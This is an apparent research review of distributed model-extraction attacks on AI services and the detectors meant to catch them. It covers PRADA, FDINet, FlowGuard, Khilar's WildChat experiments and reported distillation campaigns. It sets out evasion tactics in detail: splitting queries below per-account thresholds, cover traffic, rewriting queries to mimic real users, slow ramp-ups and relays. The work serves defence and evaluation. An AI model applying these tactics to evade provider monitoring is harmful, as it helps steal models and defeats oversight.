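An attacker needs the cryptography of covert learning only when random examples are not enough to learn from. The 2023 paper's positive result relies on the same condition: extraction is provably hard if a monitor can force every client to send queries that look like random examples, and nobody can efficiently learn the model from such examples. For language models, that condition may not hold. Khilar's small model improved by 15.9 points after training on 10,000 ready-made questions and answers, with no question chosen in response to an earlier answer.

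## Laboratory experiments that split one attack over many accounts

To test defences against split attacks, Schwarzer and colleagues built CerberusAI, an open-source program that simulates an attacker, a defended model and any number of clients. The researcher describes an experiment in a configuration file, and the program assigns the attack's queries in turn to the clients, which exist only as labels on the queries.

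### Four runs against a digit classifier

The target was a neural network that recognised handwritten digits with 98.4% accuracy. The attack made small changes to images to probe the borders between digits, and was limited to 2,500 queries. The defence, PRADA, was set to begin testing once a client had sent 50 queries. Schwarzer and colleagues ran the attack from one client and then from 400. Next they changed PRADA to keep one history for all clients, and finally they had the 400 clients send 99 ordinary images for every attack image.

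They scored the detector query by query. Precision is the share of flagged queries that belonged to the attack, and recall is the share of the attack's queries that the detector flagged. F1 combines the two and is high only if both are:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

| Run | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One client | 100.0% | 46.2% | 63.2% |
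| 400 clients, separate histories | – | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 400 clients, pooled history | 100.0% | 83.1% | 90.8% |
| 400 clients, pooled history, 99% cover traffic | 1.0% | 99.3% | 2.0% |

Even with a single client, PRADA flagged only 46.2% of the attack's queries. PRADA's wait for the first 50 queries explains only two percentage points of the shortfall. The threshold may explain more, because Schwarzer and colleagues set it to 0.90, while Juuti and colleagues used 0.96 for digits, and PRADA raises fewer alarms at a lower threshold. The defence can still be effective at this recall, because a provider can ban a client at the first alarm. Schwarzer and colleagues write that detection began as soon as the client had sent enough queries, so a ban at that point would have left the attacker with about 50 answers out of 2,500.

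When 400 clients shared the work, each sent six or seven queries. That was below the minimum sample PRADA needs before it tests a client, so it tested none of them, and the result would have been the same for any model, attack or detection threshold. Splitting the queries among 52 clients would have been enough to avoid testing. The lack of detections therefore confirms how a minimum sample works, but it does not estimate how often split attacks escape detectors in general.

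Schwarzer and colleagues do not report how good the copies were, although CerberusAI can measure this. In *CLUES*, Queyrut, Schiavoni and colleagues (2024) measured the quality of copies made by colluding accounts, with no detector in place. Their targets were small image generators with a cap on queries per account. They scored each copy by how much its images differed statistically from real ones, so lower scores are better. The original digit generator scored 40.8. With 3,000 queries per account, one account produced a copy that scored 53.7 and ten accounts produced one that scored 44.5, but fifty accounts did worse than one, with a score of 55.6.

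The training method probably explains why fifty accounts did worse than ten. Each account computed its own correction to the copy, a central server averaged the corrections, and the number of rounds was fixed. The copy therefore took no more training steps with fifty accounts than with one. Similarly, ten accounts with 100 queries each produced a worse copy (150.6) than one account with 1,000 (100.1). An attacker who collected all the answers and trained on them in one place should not have this problem.

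Pooling the histories made the split attack detectable again, and recall rose to 83.1%, well above the figure for one client. Schwarzer and colleagues do not explain the increase. The clients took turns, so the pooled history contained the same kind of attack, in the same order, as a single client's history would. One possible reason for the increase is that the pooled history also contained ordinary queries. The sample configuration in the paper starts with 500 of them, and a mixture of ordinary and manipulated distances may fit a bell curve worse than manipulated distances alone. The increase could also be due to chance, since the paper gives one figure for each run and no measure of variation.

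In that configuration, ordinary customers send queries only before and after the attack. If the pooled run had the same layout, PRADA did not have to find the attack among other people's queries, which it would have to do on a busy service.

### The run with cover traffic

Schwarzer and colleagues conclude from the last run that cover traffic can make pooled detection "operationally useless". To check this, let $a$ be the attack's share of the traffic, $R$ the recall and $F$ the share of ordinary queries that the detector flags. Then

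$$\text{precision} = \frac{aR}{aR + (1-a)F}.$$

With $a = 1\%$ and $R = 99.3\%$, a precision of 1.0% means that $F$ was also about 99%, or at least 94% allowing for rounding. The detector flagged nearly everything, so its precision equalled the attack's share of the traffic. Schwarzer and colleagues had predicted instead that cover traffic would keep the test from raising an alarm.

The paper does not include a run with the same ordinary traffic and no attack, so it does not show whether the attack caused these alarms. Pooled PRADA might have raised them anyway. At 1% of the traffic, 2,500 attack queries imply about 250,000 queries in total, but the standard collection of digit images has only 70,000. If the ordinary traffic came from that collection, most of it was repeats. A repeat of a stored image has a distance of zero from its nearest neighbour, and many zeros would distort the bell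 curve with or without an attack.

Whether these alarms were false is also debatable. In the published algorithm, the attacker's own 400 accounts send the cover queries. Schwarzer and colleagues count an alarm on such a query as a false positive because the image is harmless, but a provider deciding which accounts to close would count it as correct. The algorithm includes no one else using the service during the attack, so the run could not measure how many legitimate users such alarms would shut out.

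Cover traffic also increases the number of queries each account sends. With 250,000 queries spread over 400 accounts, each sends about 625, more than twelve times PRADA's minimum, so the original per-account test would have started on every account. Schwarzer and colleagues did not try that test in this run. Only about six of each account's queries would have been attack queries, so the accounts might well have passed. However, a provider could run both versions of PRADA, and an attacker would then have to evade both.

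Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, tested pooled detection on text and measured false alarms on attack-free traffic. They compared windows of 1,500 queries with past traffic using the maximum mean discrepancy, as VarDetect does. But they derived the threshold from the normal variation between attack-free samples and scored each window as a whole, so they did not have to decide whether a cover query was harmless.

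| Attack's share of the window | Windows flagged |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.3% |
| 5% | 59.0% |
| 10% | 93.7% |
| 25% or more | 100.0% |

In these tests, detection weakened gradually as the attack's share fell. Liu and colleagues did not test a share of 1%, where detection would presumably be much worse. Detection was also much weaker with smaller windows. In tests on a subset of the data, the detector flagged 74.4% of windows with a 5% attack share when each window held 1,500 queries, but only 1.2% when each held 100.

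Like Khilar's detectors, this one performs worse if attack queries get into the records of normal traffic. When attack queries made up 1% of those records, detection at a 5% share fell from 59.7% to 31.0%. When they made up 5% of the records, the detector raised false alarms on 62.7% of harmless windows.

### FDINet and the resemblance between accounts

FDINet tries to identify the colluding accounts themselves. As an image passes through a neural network, each layer turns it into a new set of numbers, called features. For every class, FDINet selects some typical training images as anchors. When the model assigns a query $x$ to class $c$, FDINet computes the distance between the query's features and those of each anchor $x_{c,j}$ at several layers $l$:

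$$I_j^{\,l}(x) = \left\lVert F^{\,l}(x) - F^{\,l}(x_{c,j}) \right\rVert_2 .$$

With 100 anchors and five layers, each query yields 500 distances. A small neural network, trained on the owner's images and a contrasting collection, uses these distances to classify the query as ordinary or suspicious. FDINet then averages the results over a batch of queries, usually 50 or 500, from one client.

FDINet compares two clients' distances with a *t*-test, which checks whether two averages differ by more than chance would explain. If the test finds no significant difference, FDINet classifies the clients as colluding.

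*FDINet* reports an accuracy of over 91% for all six attacks tested on a simulated platform with 100 clients, of which between two and twenty colluded. But each client sent 50,000 queries, as many as a complete attack in the paper's single-client tests. The colluders therefore did not divide an attack into small pieces, and FDINet had as much evidence about each of them as about a lone attacker.

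To save time, FDINet also begins by filtering out clients whose own queries look ordinary. If every account in an attack looks ordinary by itself, FDINet never compares them. It therefore still depends on the more careful version of the single-client assumption, in which an attacker may have several accounts but each can be detected by itself.

The 91% figure is hard to interpret because FDINet classifies pairs of clients. A platform with 100 clients has 4,950 pairs, and 20 colluders form 190 of them. A detector that never flagged any pair would be correct on the other 4,760, giving it an accuracy of 96.2%. However, the paper's formula seems to count only pairs of colluders. In that case, 91% is a respectable detection rate, but it doesn't measure how often FDINet wrongly flags other pairs.

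FDINet could often flag honest customers as colluding, since it treats the lack of a clear difference between accounts as a sign of collusion. Two honest customers with similar photographs may show no clear difference, and would avoid being flagged only if the first filter had removed them. FDINet also had trouble distinguishing two separate attacks that took their images from the same collection. It seems to detect when images come from a common source, which doesn't necessarily mean that the accounts have a common operator.

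An attacker can also hide from the first filter with cover traffic, which the designers estimate would raise total queries to between 2.5 and 5.8 times the original number. The attacker can also adjust each image so that its features resemble those of a training image. On a classifier of small photographs, this cut the detection of KnockoffNets from about 80% to 32%.

### FlowGuard: judging the query alone

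Most of the CerberusAI team also worked on FlowGuard, which ignores accounts altogether. It uses a normalising flow, a model that learns a reversible path between real data and random noise. For a query $x$, the flow $f_\theta$ runs along this path to a noise value $z_0$ and computes

$$\log p(x) = \log p_0(z_0) - \int_0^1 \nabla \cdot f_\theta(z_t, t)\, dt .$$

The first term measures how typical the noise value is. The second adds up the divergence, $\nabla \cdot f_\theta$, to correct for how much the flow stretches or compresses the data. If the result is below a threshold, FlowGuard blocks the query.

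FlowGuard is meant for the intrusion detectors of energy systems, but its designers tested it on a classifier of small photographs. They used two attacks, MAZE and DisGUIDE, which generate all their images without real data. Each test had 200 attack queries and 200 ordinary ones. The attack queries came first from one client and then from 100 clients, which sent an average of two each. The table shows the share of each kind of query that the detectors flagged.

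| Detector | Attacking clients | MAZE queries | DisGUIDE queries | Ordinary queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA | 1 | 84.0% | 83.3% | 0.0% |
| PRADA | 100 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| FDINet | 1 | 54.5% | 100.0% | 53.0% |
| FDINet | 100 | 50.0% | 100.0% | 53.0% |
| FlowGuard | 1 | 96.5% | 100.0% | 17.0% |
| FlowGuard | 100 | 96.5% | 100.0% | 17.0% |

FlowGuard does not use the client's identity, so its results had to be the same for one client and for 100. The test is more informative about the content filter, which caught nearly all the generated images but also flagged about one in six ordinary images.

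That false-alarm rate looks tolerable only because half of the queries were attacks, which made 85% of the alarms correct. If attack queries made up 1% of the traffic, as in the run with cover traffic, only about 5% of the alarms would be correct. A better threshold would help against DisGUIDE, because almost all its images scored lower than the ordinary ones. It would help less against MAZE, whose scores overlapped with those of ordinary images.

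The comparison may be unfair to FDINet. *FlowGuard* scores each query individually, whereas FDINet's designers average over at least 50 because they consider a single query too unreliable. With batches of 50, they reported false-alarm rates of at most 4.1% on the same kind of photographs, compared with 53% in this comparison.

FlowGuard could still force an attacker to send many more queries. If only 3.5% of MAZE's queries get past the filter, the attacker has to send about 29 for every answer. But 200 queries are a tiny part of an attack that may need 20 million, and the attacker's image generator keeps learning throughout, so the test does not show whether its later images would still look unusual. The designers acknowledge that they ran each test only once and that an attacker could train the generator to produce images that the filter accepts.

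An attacker with real images of the right kind would not need a generator. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019), which examined this case with KnockoffNets, reports that a check for unusual inputs can detect an attacker who sends unrelated images. But an attacker who knows the model's task and has enough unlabelled images from the same source as its training data can be "virtually undetectable". FlowGuard's designers limit their claims to attacks without real data.

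Honest customers may also send images that differ from the training data. *Defense Against Model Stealing Based on Account-Aware Distribution Discrepancy* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which introduced D-ADD, tested how this affects two older methods that score each image alone. The model recognised digits, and the attacker sent pictures of clothes. The researchers set the thresholds so that 95% of honest queries would pass. When the honest digits came from the same collection as the training data, the two methods missed 5.3% and 2.2% of the attack's queries. When the digits came from another collection, the methods missed 56.8% and 53.1%, because thresholds loose enough to accept unfamiliar digits also let many of the clothes through.

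D-ADD's own detector, which used each account's last 16 queries, missed only 8.0% in the harder case. A short history therefore helped to distinguish a customer with unusual images from an attacker. FlowGuard resists split attacks by doing without this history, so it loses that help. Its designers did not test it with honest images from a different source, so its false-alarm rate may be higher than 17% in a public service.

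### Different tests and simulated customers

PRADA's results vary widely between laboratories, even when the attack comes from one client. In *FDINet*'s tests, PRADA flagged no attacks after 50 queries. After 500, it flagged at least 97% of attacks that used manipulated images, but at most 39% of those that used natural or fully generated ones. In *FlowGuard*'s tests, it flagged 84% of MAZE's generated images in an attack of only 200 queries. When Liu and colleagues applied PRADA to text, it flagged 49.0% of attackers and 51.6% of honest users, which is no better than chance.

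These percentages vary partly because the experiments used different models, attacks and thresholds, and partly because they counted alarms differently, by query, batch or client. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025) describes a similar problem in research on attacks, where results are hard to compare because designs and evaluations aren't standardised. PRADA's failure when every account stays below its minimum generalises more easily than any of these percentages because it depends only on the detection rule.

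The image experiments mostly simulate honest customers with random samples from a collection of pictures, so the simulated customers lack the benign coordination that Khilar describes among real users. A detector that looks for similar accounts could raise far more false alarms on a real service than in the laboratory.

*Inference-Layer Security* (Lee, 2026) simulated a language-model service whose users included groups of accounts acting together in campaigns. The characteristics of each session depended on the account's past behaviour and on any campaign it belonged to. Lee trained a detector to classify individual sessions and measured its precision averaged over all levels of recall, where 1 is perfect. The detector scored 0.993 against the true labels, but 0.313 against the labels a real safety team would have, which arrive late and contain errors.

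Lee concludes that the detector was more accurate than the labels used to evaluate it. The simulation shows this because it records which accounts were attackers. A real provider would see only the lower score and could not easily tell whether the detector or the labels caused it.

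## Tests on records of real chat users

Simulated customers behave as a researcher programmed them, so they cannot show how often real people's queries happen to resemble each other. Khilar therefore used records of real conversations to test whether a provider could find a group of colluding accounts if it could pool all queries but had no other way to link the accounts.

### The chat records and the inserted accounts

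The records come from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT models. Its makers offered people free access to the models in exchange for permission to collect and share their chats. Khilar used the English messages and treated each scrambled IP address as an account.

He designed his detectors on about a million messages from 98,331 addresses, sent between April 2023 and April 2024, and tested them on the last 24 weeks of that period. Because he kept adjusting the design after seeing results from those weeks, the results probably overstate how well the detectors work. He therefore froze the whole method, wrote down 13 predictions and ran it once on 17 later weeks, from 6 May to 1 September 2024, which he had not used in the design. Across the project, he recorded 184 predictions before running the experiments, and 74 failed.

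For each attack, Khilar took a group of accounts that had sent at least ten queries in the week and replaced 50 of those accounts with colluding ones. The colluding accounts together sent about 1,640 queries a week, or about 33 each, which was typical for the group. In most attacks they sent machine-generated school mathematics problems from a public dataset. In the diluted version, half of each colluding account's queries were cover traffic, taken from real WildChat users whom Khilar had set aside. Khilar counted an alarm as a detection only if the same traffic without the attack did not set it off.

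The groups were small, with at most 364 accounts, so the colluding accounts made up between 14% and 50% of each. Fifty colluding accounts among 100,000 would make up 0.05%.

### How the detector finds a group

The first step summarises what each account asks about. A language model called an encoder turns a query $x$ into a list of numbers $\varphi(x)$, with similar lists for queries on similar subjects. For an account $a$ that has sent $n_a$ queries, the detector then computes

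$$\rho_a(\omega_j) = \sum_{k=1}^{n_a} e^{-\mathrm{i}\,\omega_j \cdot \varphi(x_k)}$$

for several hundred randomly chosen $\omega_j$. Each term of the sum is an arrow of length one, whose angle depends on the subject of the query. If an account keeps returning to one subject, its arrows point in similar directions and add up to a long one. If its subjects vary, the arrows largely cancel.

Some subjects are always popular, so the second step compares each account with all traffic from the previous four weeks:

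$$y_a = \Sigma^{-1/2}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{n_a}}\,\rho_a - \sqrt{n_a}\;\mu\right).$$

Here $\mu$ is the average contribution of one ordinary query, and $\Sigma$ describes how these contributions vary, separately and together. The value $y_a$ then measures the account's deviation from recent traffic. If the account's queries are a random sample of that traffic, the deviation is due only to chance.

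In the third step, the detector looks for accounts that deviate in the same direction. It stacks the $r$ numbers in each account's $y_a$ into a matrix $Y$, with one row per account, and computes

$$C = \frac{YY^{\top}}{r}.$$

An entry of $C$ is large and positive when two accounts deviate from normal traffic in the same way. The strongest pattern in $C$, its leading eigenvector, gives each account a weight. The detector then selects the smallest group of accounts whose weights add up to half the total.

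The fourth step scores this group. The detector measures how concentrated the group's pooled queries are at a broad scale, where they need only share a subject, and at a fine scale, where they have to be nearly identical. The score is

$$T = \ln S_{\text{broad}} - \ln S_{\text{fine}},$$

where $S$ is 1 for unrelated queries and rises with concentration. A group that shares a subject without sending near-copies gets a high score. Ordinary groups tend to score lower because many of them send near-copies, for example from a shared template.

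The detector raises an alarm if the score exceeds 99% of the scores from past weeks. It always uses whole weeks because shuffling queries between accounts, though an easier way to simulate attack-free traffic, would break up the groups of similar users that the detector has to tolerate. Past weeks go out of date, however. When Khilar set thresholds on early weeks and never updated them, they produced alarms in 12% of later attack-free weeks instead of 1%.

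### Removing each account's own contribution

This first version of the detector caught 85% of undiluted mathematics campaigns in one run on the development weeks, but only 21% when half the queries were ordinary. The weakness comes from the diagonal of $C$, which holds each account's comparison with itself. Someone who asks only about chemistry homework gets a very large diagonal entry and can dominate the strongest pattern without resembling anyone else.

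A simplified example without chance variation shows how dilution exploits this. Suppose 50 colluding accounts each deviate by one unit in the direction of mathematics, contributing $50 \times 1^2 = 50$ to that direction. A chemistry student who deviates by five units contributes $5^2 = 25$, so the colluding accounts dominate. If they replace half their queries with ordinary ones, each deviation shrinks to half a unit and their total falls to $50 \times 0.5^2 = 12.5$. This is less than the student's 25, so the detector selects the student instead.

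Khilar's solution is to delete the diagonal and scale every account's deviation to the same length. He also subtracts the average deviation of all accounts in that week, so that a shift in everyone's interests does not look like collusion. If $\tilde Y$ is $Y$ after that subtraction, and $\Delta$ is the diagonal matrix of the accounts' squared lengths, the new matrix is

$$R = \Delta^{-1/2}\left(\tilde Y \tilde Y^{\top} - \Delta\right)\Delta^{-1/2}.$$

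In the example, each colluding account now matches 49 others perfectly, whether or not it is diluted, and their pattern has a strength of 49. The student matches nobody and has a strength of zero. Real accounts also vary by chance, and this variation makes up a larger part of a diluted account's deviation, so dilution still makes detection harder, though much less than before. Khilar calls this version hollowed selection.

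He also tried a third version, which takes up to 20 patterns from $R$ instead of only the strongest, scores a group for each, and keeps the highest score.

### Results from the 17 later weeks

The table shows how often each version raised an alarm in the single frozen test.

| Traffic inserted into the week | First version | Hollowed selection | Up to 20 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (false-alarm rate) | 1.8% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
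| Mathematics problems from 50 accounts | 86% | 100% | 97% |
| The same, half diluted | 0% | 57% | 0% |
| Real users' messages, half of them about mathematics | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Real users' messages, chosen at random | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Legitimate benchmark run from ten accounts | 87% | 100% | 97% |
| Legitimate benchmark run from three accounts | 88% | 34% | 93% |

Hollowed selection caught the undiluted campaign every week and was the only version that also caught the diluted one. Its detection rate for diluted campaigns was 50–57% across three runs with different random choices. The rate rose to 89% with another encoder, and to 96% when Khilar included every account with at least five queries in the week, although the colluding accounts then made up a smaller share of the group.

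The frozen test changed the ranking of the detectors. The version with up to 20 groups caught about 40% of diluted campaigns in the development weeks, close to hollowed selection's 46% to 48%, but caught none in the later weeks.

All three false-alarm rates were nearly twice the intended 1%, and they are uncertain because they come from only 17 weeks. Khilar tested many groups of accounts from each week, but groups from the same week resemble one another. On the development weeks, hollowed selection raised no false alarms in 960 groups, but he calculates that the true rate could have been as high as 12% because the groups came from only 24 weeks.

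Tests that judged accounts one at a time caught at most 1% of the campaigns on the development weeks. At 33 queries a week, an account would take more than three weeks to reach the roughly 100 that PRADA needs before it starts testing. Khilar used a per-account test based on the same topic summaries and did not run PRADA or SEAT. SEAT might have done no better. When Liu and colleagues applied SEAT's original rule to text, it flagged 15.0% of attackers who had not split their queries and 14.3% of honest users.

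### Comparison with the traffic-window test

Khilar's strongest baseline was the pooled test by Liu, Guo and Dong, which checks whether a window of traffic differs from past traffic. Liu and colleagues compare each window with 20 random batches of past benign queries and average the differences. They also compare 1,000 pairs of benign batches and set the threshold at the value that 95% of those differences fall below. The method needs no examples of attacks and ignores which account sent each query.

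The reported 59.0% detection rate for windows with a 5% attack share is an average over 14 combinations of attack and ordinary traffic, whose results varied widely. The test caught every window when the attacker wrapped reading questions in a fixed template, but only 4% of windows when the attacker sent sentences based on Wikipedia and honest users sent questions that also drew on Wikipedia.

Khilar ran his own version of the test on the 24 development weeks. It caught 60% of the undiluted mathematics campaigns, but raised false alarms in 11.6% of attack-free cases, compared with the 0.3% that Liu and colleagues report. The difference is probably because Liu and colleagues split a single collection of benign queries into a reference part and a test part, so both had the same mix of subjects. Real users' interests change from week to week, and a test for any change in the traffic will respond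 to that too.

To compare the methods on equal terms, Khilar adjusted the thresholds afterwards so that each had a false-alarm rate of 1%. His first version then caught 80% of the campaigns, and the traffic-window test caught 58%. The order could reverse with looser thresholds, because the traffic-window test was slightly better at separating weeks with and without an attack across all possible thresholds. However, an alarm from the traffic-window test covers the whole window, so a provider would still have to find the accounts responsible.

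### Ordinary users who set off the alarm

Khilar's detector seems to respond whenever several accounts concentrate on a subject that ordinary users rarely ask about, whatever their reason. It caught questions written by people more often (94%) than machine-generated ones (79%), and adding exact repeats to the attack hardly reduced detection. These results contradicted Khilar's expectation that his score would recognise machine-generated datasets, whose questions share a subject but contain few duplicates.

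Companies that evaluate language models often send a model every question in a standard benchmark, and may divide the work among several accounts. When Khilar inserted a run of GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, from ten accounts, hollowed selection flagged it in all the later weeks, as often as it flagged the undiluted attack. The 1.9% false-alarm rate does not include these runs. On a service whose customers often test models, most alarms could come from evaluations.

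Groups of evaluators or attackers are much harder to detect when their queries cover a broad range of topics. On the development weeks, the first version flagged only 2% to 7% of runs of MMLU, a benchmark that covers many academic subjects, and caught only 1% of attacks that used Alpaca, a dataset of general instructions. The high detection rates therefore apply to attackers who want one unusual skill, and are weak evidence about attackers who want a general assistant.

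Khilar also measured benign coordination directly. For each attack-free week, he divided the strength of the main pattern in $R$ by its strength after shuffling the queries between accounts. A ratio of 1 means that real accounts are no more alike than chance would make them. The ratio was 1.14 in the development weeks and 2.22 in the later ones (3.06 with the second encoder), so the same website's users were clearly more alike less than a year later. A provider would therefore have to measure the ratio repeatedly on its own traffic rather than take it from another study.

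### Campaigns that grow slowly

Khilar measured how much a slow start weakens his detectors by testing them on a campaign that grew steadily through the eight weeks before the test. Once the campaign reached full size, its detection rate was lower than that of a campaign that started abruptly: 32% instead of 98% with hollowed selection, 2% instead of 80% with the first version, and zero instead of 89% with the version that had up to 20 groups.

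A longer history gives little protection. The threshold is the score that only 1% of past cases exceed, so if more than 1% of those cases contain the attack, its own high scores can set the threshold. On the development weeks, Khilar compared new traffic with a fixed set of early weeks instead. This raised the first version's detection rate from 12% to 44%, but also raised false alarms to 5.2%.

The attacker collects answers while the campaign grows. If the weekly volume rose in eight equal steps to 1,640 queries, the attacker would have about 7,400 answers by the end, more than twice the 3,000 that gave the small student model its 10.4-point gain.

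### Small shares of colluding accounts

Khilar tested populations of 1,000 and 2,500 accounts, of which 0.4% to 2.5% were colluding, and found no detector that caught a useful share of campaigns while keeping false alarms under control. This is the most serious limit for a large provider, because 50 colluding accounts would make up far less than 2.5% of the accounts on a busy service.

To find out which step failed, he built larger populations by combining accounts from different weeks of the year. As the share of colluding accounts fell from 20% to 0.5%, the first version's detection rate fell from 100% to zero. But when he gave the scoring step the true list of colluding accounts, their score exceeded the threshold at every population size, which showed that the detector was failing because it selected the wrong accounts.

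The version with up to 20 groups was designed for this situation. It found between 93% and 100% of undiluted campaigns, even among 10,000 accounts. However, Khilar set its threshold using the same attack-free samples he tested it on, which a provider cannot do. With a threshold based only on past data, the false-alarm rate was at least 5%. Mixing accounts from different weeks also breaks up groups of people who were reacting to the same event or deadline, so these populations probably contained less benign coordination than real ones.

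Dividing a large population into smaller groups did not help either. When each group contained only one colluding account, every detector failed in all 352 tests. The division recreated the problem of judging accounts separately, because no group contained two colluding accounts to compare.

The results were much better when the provider already knew some of the accounts. Given 30% of a campaign's accounts, Khilar added the 50 other accounts whose deviations most closely matched theirs. This recovered 96% to 100% of the whole campaign in populations of 2,500 to 10,000, although he assumed that the provider knew how many accounts to look for.

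### Finding the other accounts by timing

Even when the first version raised a correct alarm, it identified only 12% to 31% of the colluding accounts. Khilar (2026), in *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, looked for the remaining accounts using the times at which requests start and answers finish, without reading the queries.

An attacker with many accounts needs software to decide which account sends each request. Suppose eight copies of a program share 40 accounts, and each copy waits for an answer before sending its next request. At most eight accounts can be busy at once, and whenever one goes idle, another soon starts. Independent customers do not take turns like this. The method starts from a few known accounts and ranks all others by how well their activity fits into the gaps in the known accounts' activity.

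Khilar tested this on a small experimental service with 742 accounts, and on three hours of records from Chutes, a real service that runs AI models, into which he inserted his own groups of accounts. He started with 20% of each group's accounts and observed 20 minutes of traffic. For several common ways of distributing requests, a randomly chosen member of the group ranked above a randomly chosen outsider 92% to 100% of the time. This fell to between 64% and 81% for software that keeps using one account until the provider refuses a request or a time limit passes. If each copy of the program always uses its own account, there is no turn-taking to detect, and the accounts look like separate customers running long jobs.

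One of the inserted groups represented a legitimate company that spread its work over ten accounts. The method ranked the company's accounts perfectly and gave the group the same classification as an attacker who picks accounts at random. Timing can therefore show that accounts probably share software, but a provider would need other evidence that their owner is copying the model.

### What a hidden campaign learns

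An attacker who escapes detection gains little if the queries don't improve the copy. Khilar therefore trained a small language model on the questions and answers that each campaign would have collected. This was the 360-million-parameter student that started at 3.5% on GSM8K. The answers came from public datasets and from ChatGPT's recorded replies in WildChat. The table shows the gains from campaigns of 3,000 queries.

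| Campaign | Gain in percentage points | Share of the undiluted gain | Escaped every detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems, undiluted | 10.4 | 100% | no |
| Half mathematics problems, half ordinary queries | 7.6 | 73% | no |
| Problems rewritten to sound like real users | 4.4 | 42% | yes |
| Real users' messages, half of them about mathematics | 2.2 | 21% | yes |

The third campaign was the most successful of those that escaped. To build it, Khilar had a language model rewrite 5,000 mathematics problems in the style of WildChat users. A classifier could still tell all but 395 of them from real messages. He then selected from all the rewrites, with repetition, until the mix resembled real users' mathematics questions as closely as the classifier could measure. For training the student, the resulting set was equivalent to only about 151 different problems, so lack of variety probably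 explains much of the loss.

An attacker might have better material than this test used. The model that rewrote the problems had only 1.5 billion parameters, and someone copying a leading model could have the leading model do the rewriting. An attacker who ran a relay would not need to imitate users at all.

The 42% figure also comes from only one small student model, one benchmark and two training runs. The test had 400 problems, so a gain of 4.4 points is about 18 more correct answers. Mixing in ordinary queries to hide the attack may not reduce the gain for other students. The small model that already had the skill gained just as much from 100 queries when half of them were ordinary.

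Liu and colleagues measured a similar trade-off on a different task, classifying film reviews as positive or negative. When the attacker chose queries that looked more like ordinary traffic, detection of attacks making up 5% of a window fell from 84% to 70%, and the copy's accuracy fell from 76.4% to 67.4%. The detector still caught every attack that made up 10% or more of a window.

Both experiments show that hiding can reduce what an attacker learns, but getting caught may reduce it less. Khilar's detectors examine traffic a week at a time. They typically caught the undiluted campaign in its first week, but by then the attacker had 1,640 answers, enough for a gain of 8.8 points. That is twice what the best hidden campaign gained with 3,000 queries. Hollowed selection also flagged only about half of the colluding accounts, so a provider that banned every flagged account would leave the others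 running. For the undiluted campaign to gain less than a hidden one, the provider would have to detect the group within days.

### How closely WildChat resembles a commercial service

An IP address is a poor substitute for an account. Several people can share an address, which mixes their interests and makes the "account" look less focused than a real one. One person can also appear under several addresses, for example by using a virtual private network, and these addresses resemble each other and look like a coordinated group. Khilar suspects that this explains some of the heavy users with near-identical messages in his data.

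In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) filtered a later, larger release of WildChat before studying it. They removed addresses associated with more than three countries, states or languages, and addresses with more than 161 conversations. These were only 3,099 of the 1.8 million addresses, but they had produced about a fifth of the conversations.

They then compared WildChat with conversations from about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot. WildChat users most resembled Copilot's heaviest users. Even among people who used WildChat on ten days or fewer, 14.5% of conversations were about programming and 21.6% were creative writing, compared with 5.1% and 3.5% among similar Copilot users. Such differences could change Khilar's results, because his detectors measure how far a group departs from ordinary traffic. The same mathematics campaign would stand out less on a service used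 mainly by students than on one used mainly for shopping advice.

Hicke and Tomlinson also found many automated requests in WildChat that repeat the same template with different content. The worst surges in these requests came after August 2024, so Khilar's test weeks largely avoided them. His data is therefore cleaner, but less like the traffic of a company that sells API access, where automated requests are normal. Such a company would probably see more benign coordination than WildChat contains.

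Khilar's inserted accounts were also artificial. For campaigns that used real messages, he drew the messages at random from many users, so each account covered a wider range of subjects than most people do. Hollowed selection gave even these harmless random mixtures higher scores than ordinary traffic in most comparisons, though not high enough to raise an alarm. It may therefore have partly measured how he built the accounts. He also monitored only accounts with at least ten queries in a week, or five in some tests, so an attacker who spread queries across enough accounts to keep each one below that limit would not have appeared in his data.

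## Distillation campaigns reported by AI companies and governments

Khilar had to construct his colluding accounts because AI companies do not publish logs of real attacks. In 2026, several companies described campaigns they had found on their own services. The companies could use evidence that Khilar did not have, such as payment details and network addresses, and they named the companies they held responsible. Outsiders cannot check most of the figures they reported.

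### Anthropic's reports from February and September

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of copying the abilities of its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies used proxy services, which run large numbers of accounts and resell access. These services spread their traffic across Anthropic's API and the cloud companies that also offer Claude. The network with more than 20,000 accounts also mixed distillation with requests from unrelated customers. This hides an attacker's queries cheaply, because the other customers pay for their own. When Anthropic banned accounts, new ones replaced them within hours, according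 to Just Security, an online journal of law and security policy.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes distillation campaigns by seven Chinese companies. The largest was Alibaba's, with over 151 million exchanges between May and July. At its peak, more than 3,500 accounts made nearly 3 million exchanges a day. One pool of nearly 5,000 accounts used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and household internet connections to hide who was behind them. When Anthropic banned that pool, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second one.

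Zhipu, known outside China as Z.ai, used far fewer accounts. It rotated through 273 of them over ten days in June to collect Claude's hidden reasoning, the text a model writes while working through a problem, which customers normally see only in summary. Anthropic counted 770,609 exchanges in this operation, and attributed over 3.4 million exchanges to Zhipu over 17 days in June and July.

### Requests from other companies' customers

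Over ten days, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests from its own customers to Claude through 5,380 accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. The customers thought they were using Moonshot's Kimi model. Moonshot showed them Claude's replies and kept at least some of the exchanges for training.

DeepSeek did the same with some of its customers, selecting them by the programming tools they used. Anthropic attributed more than 12.1 million exchanges over 14 days in July to DeepSeek.

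Both companies were acting as relays, the case that Khilar did not simulate. A relay whose traffic exactly matched that of ordinary users would escape any test based on queries alone. Anthropic could still find these two because their accounts left other evidence.

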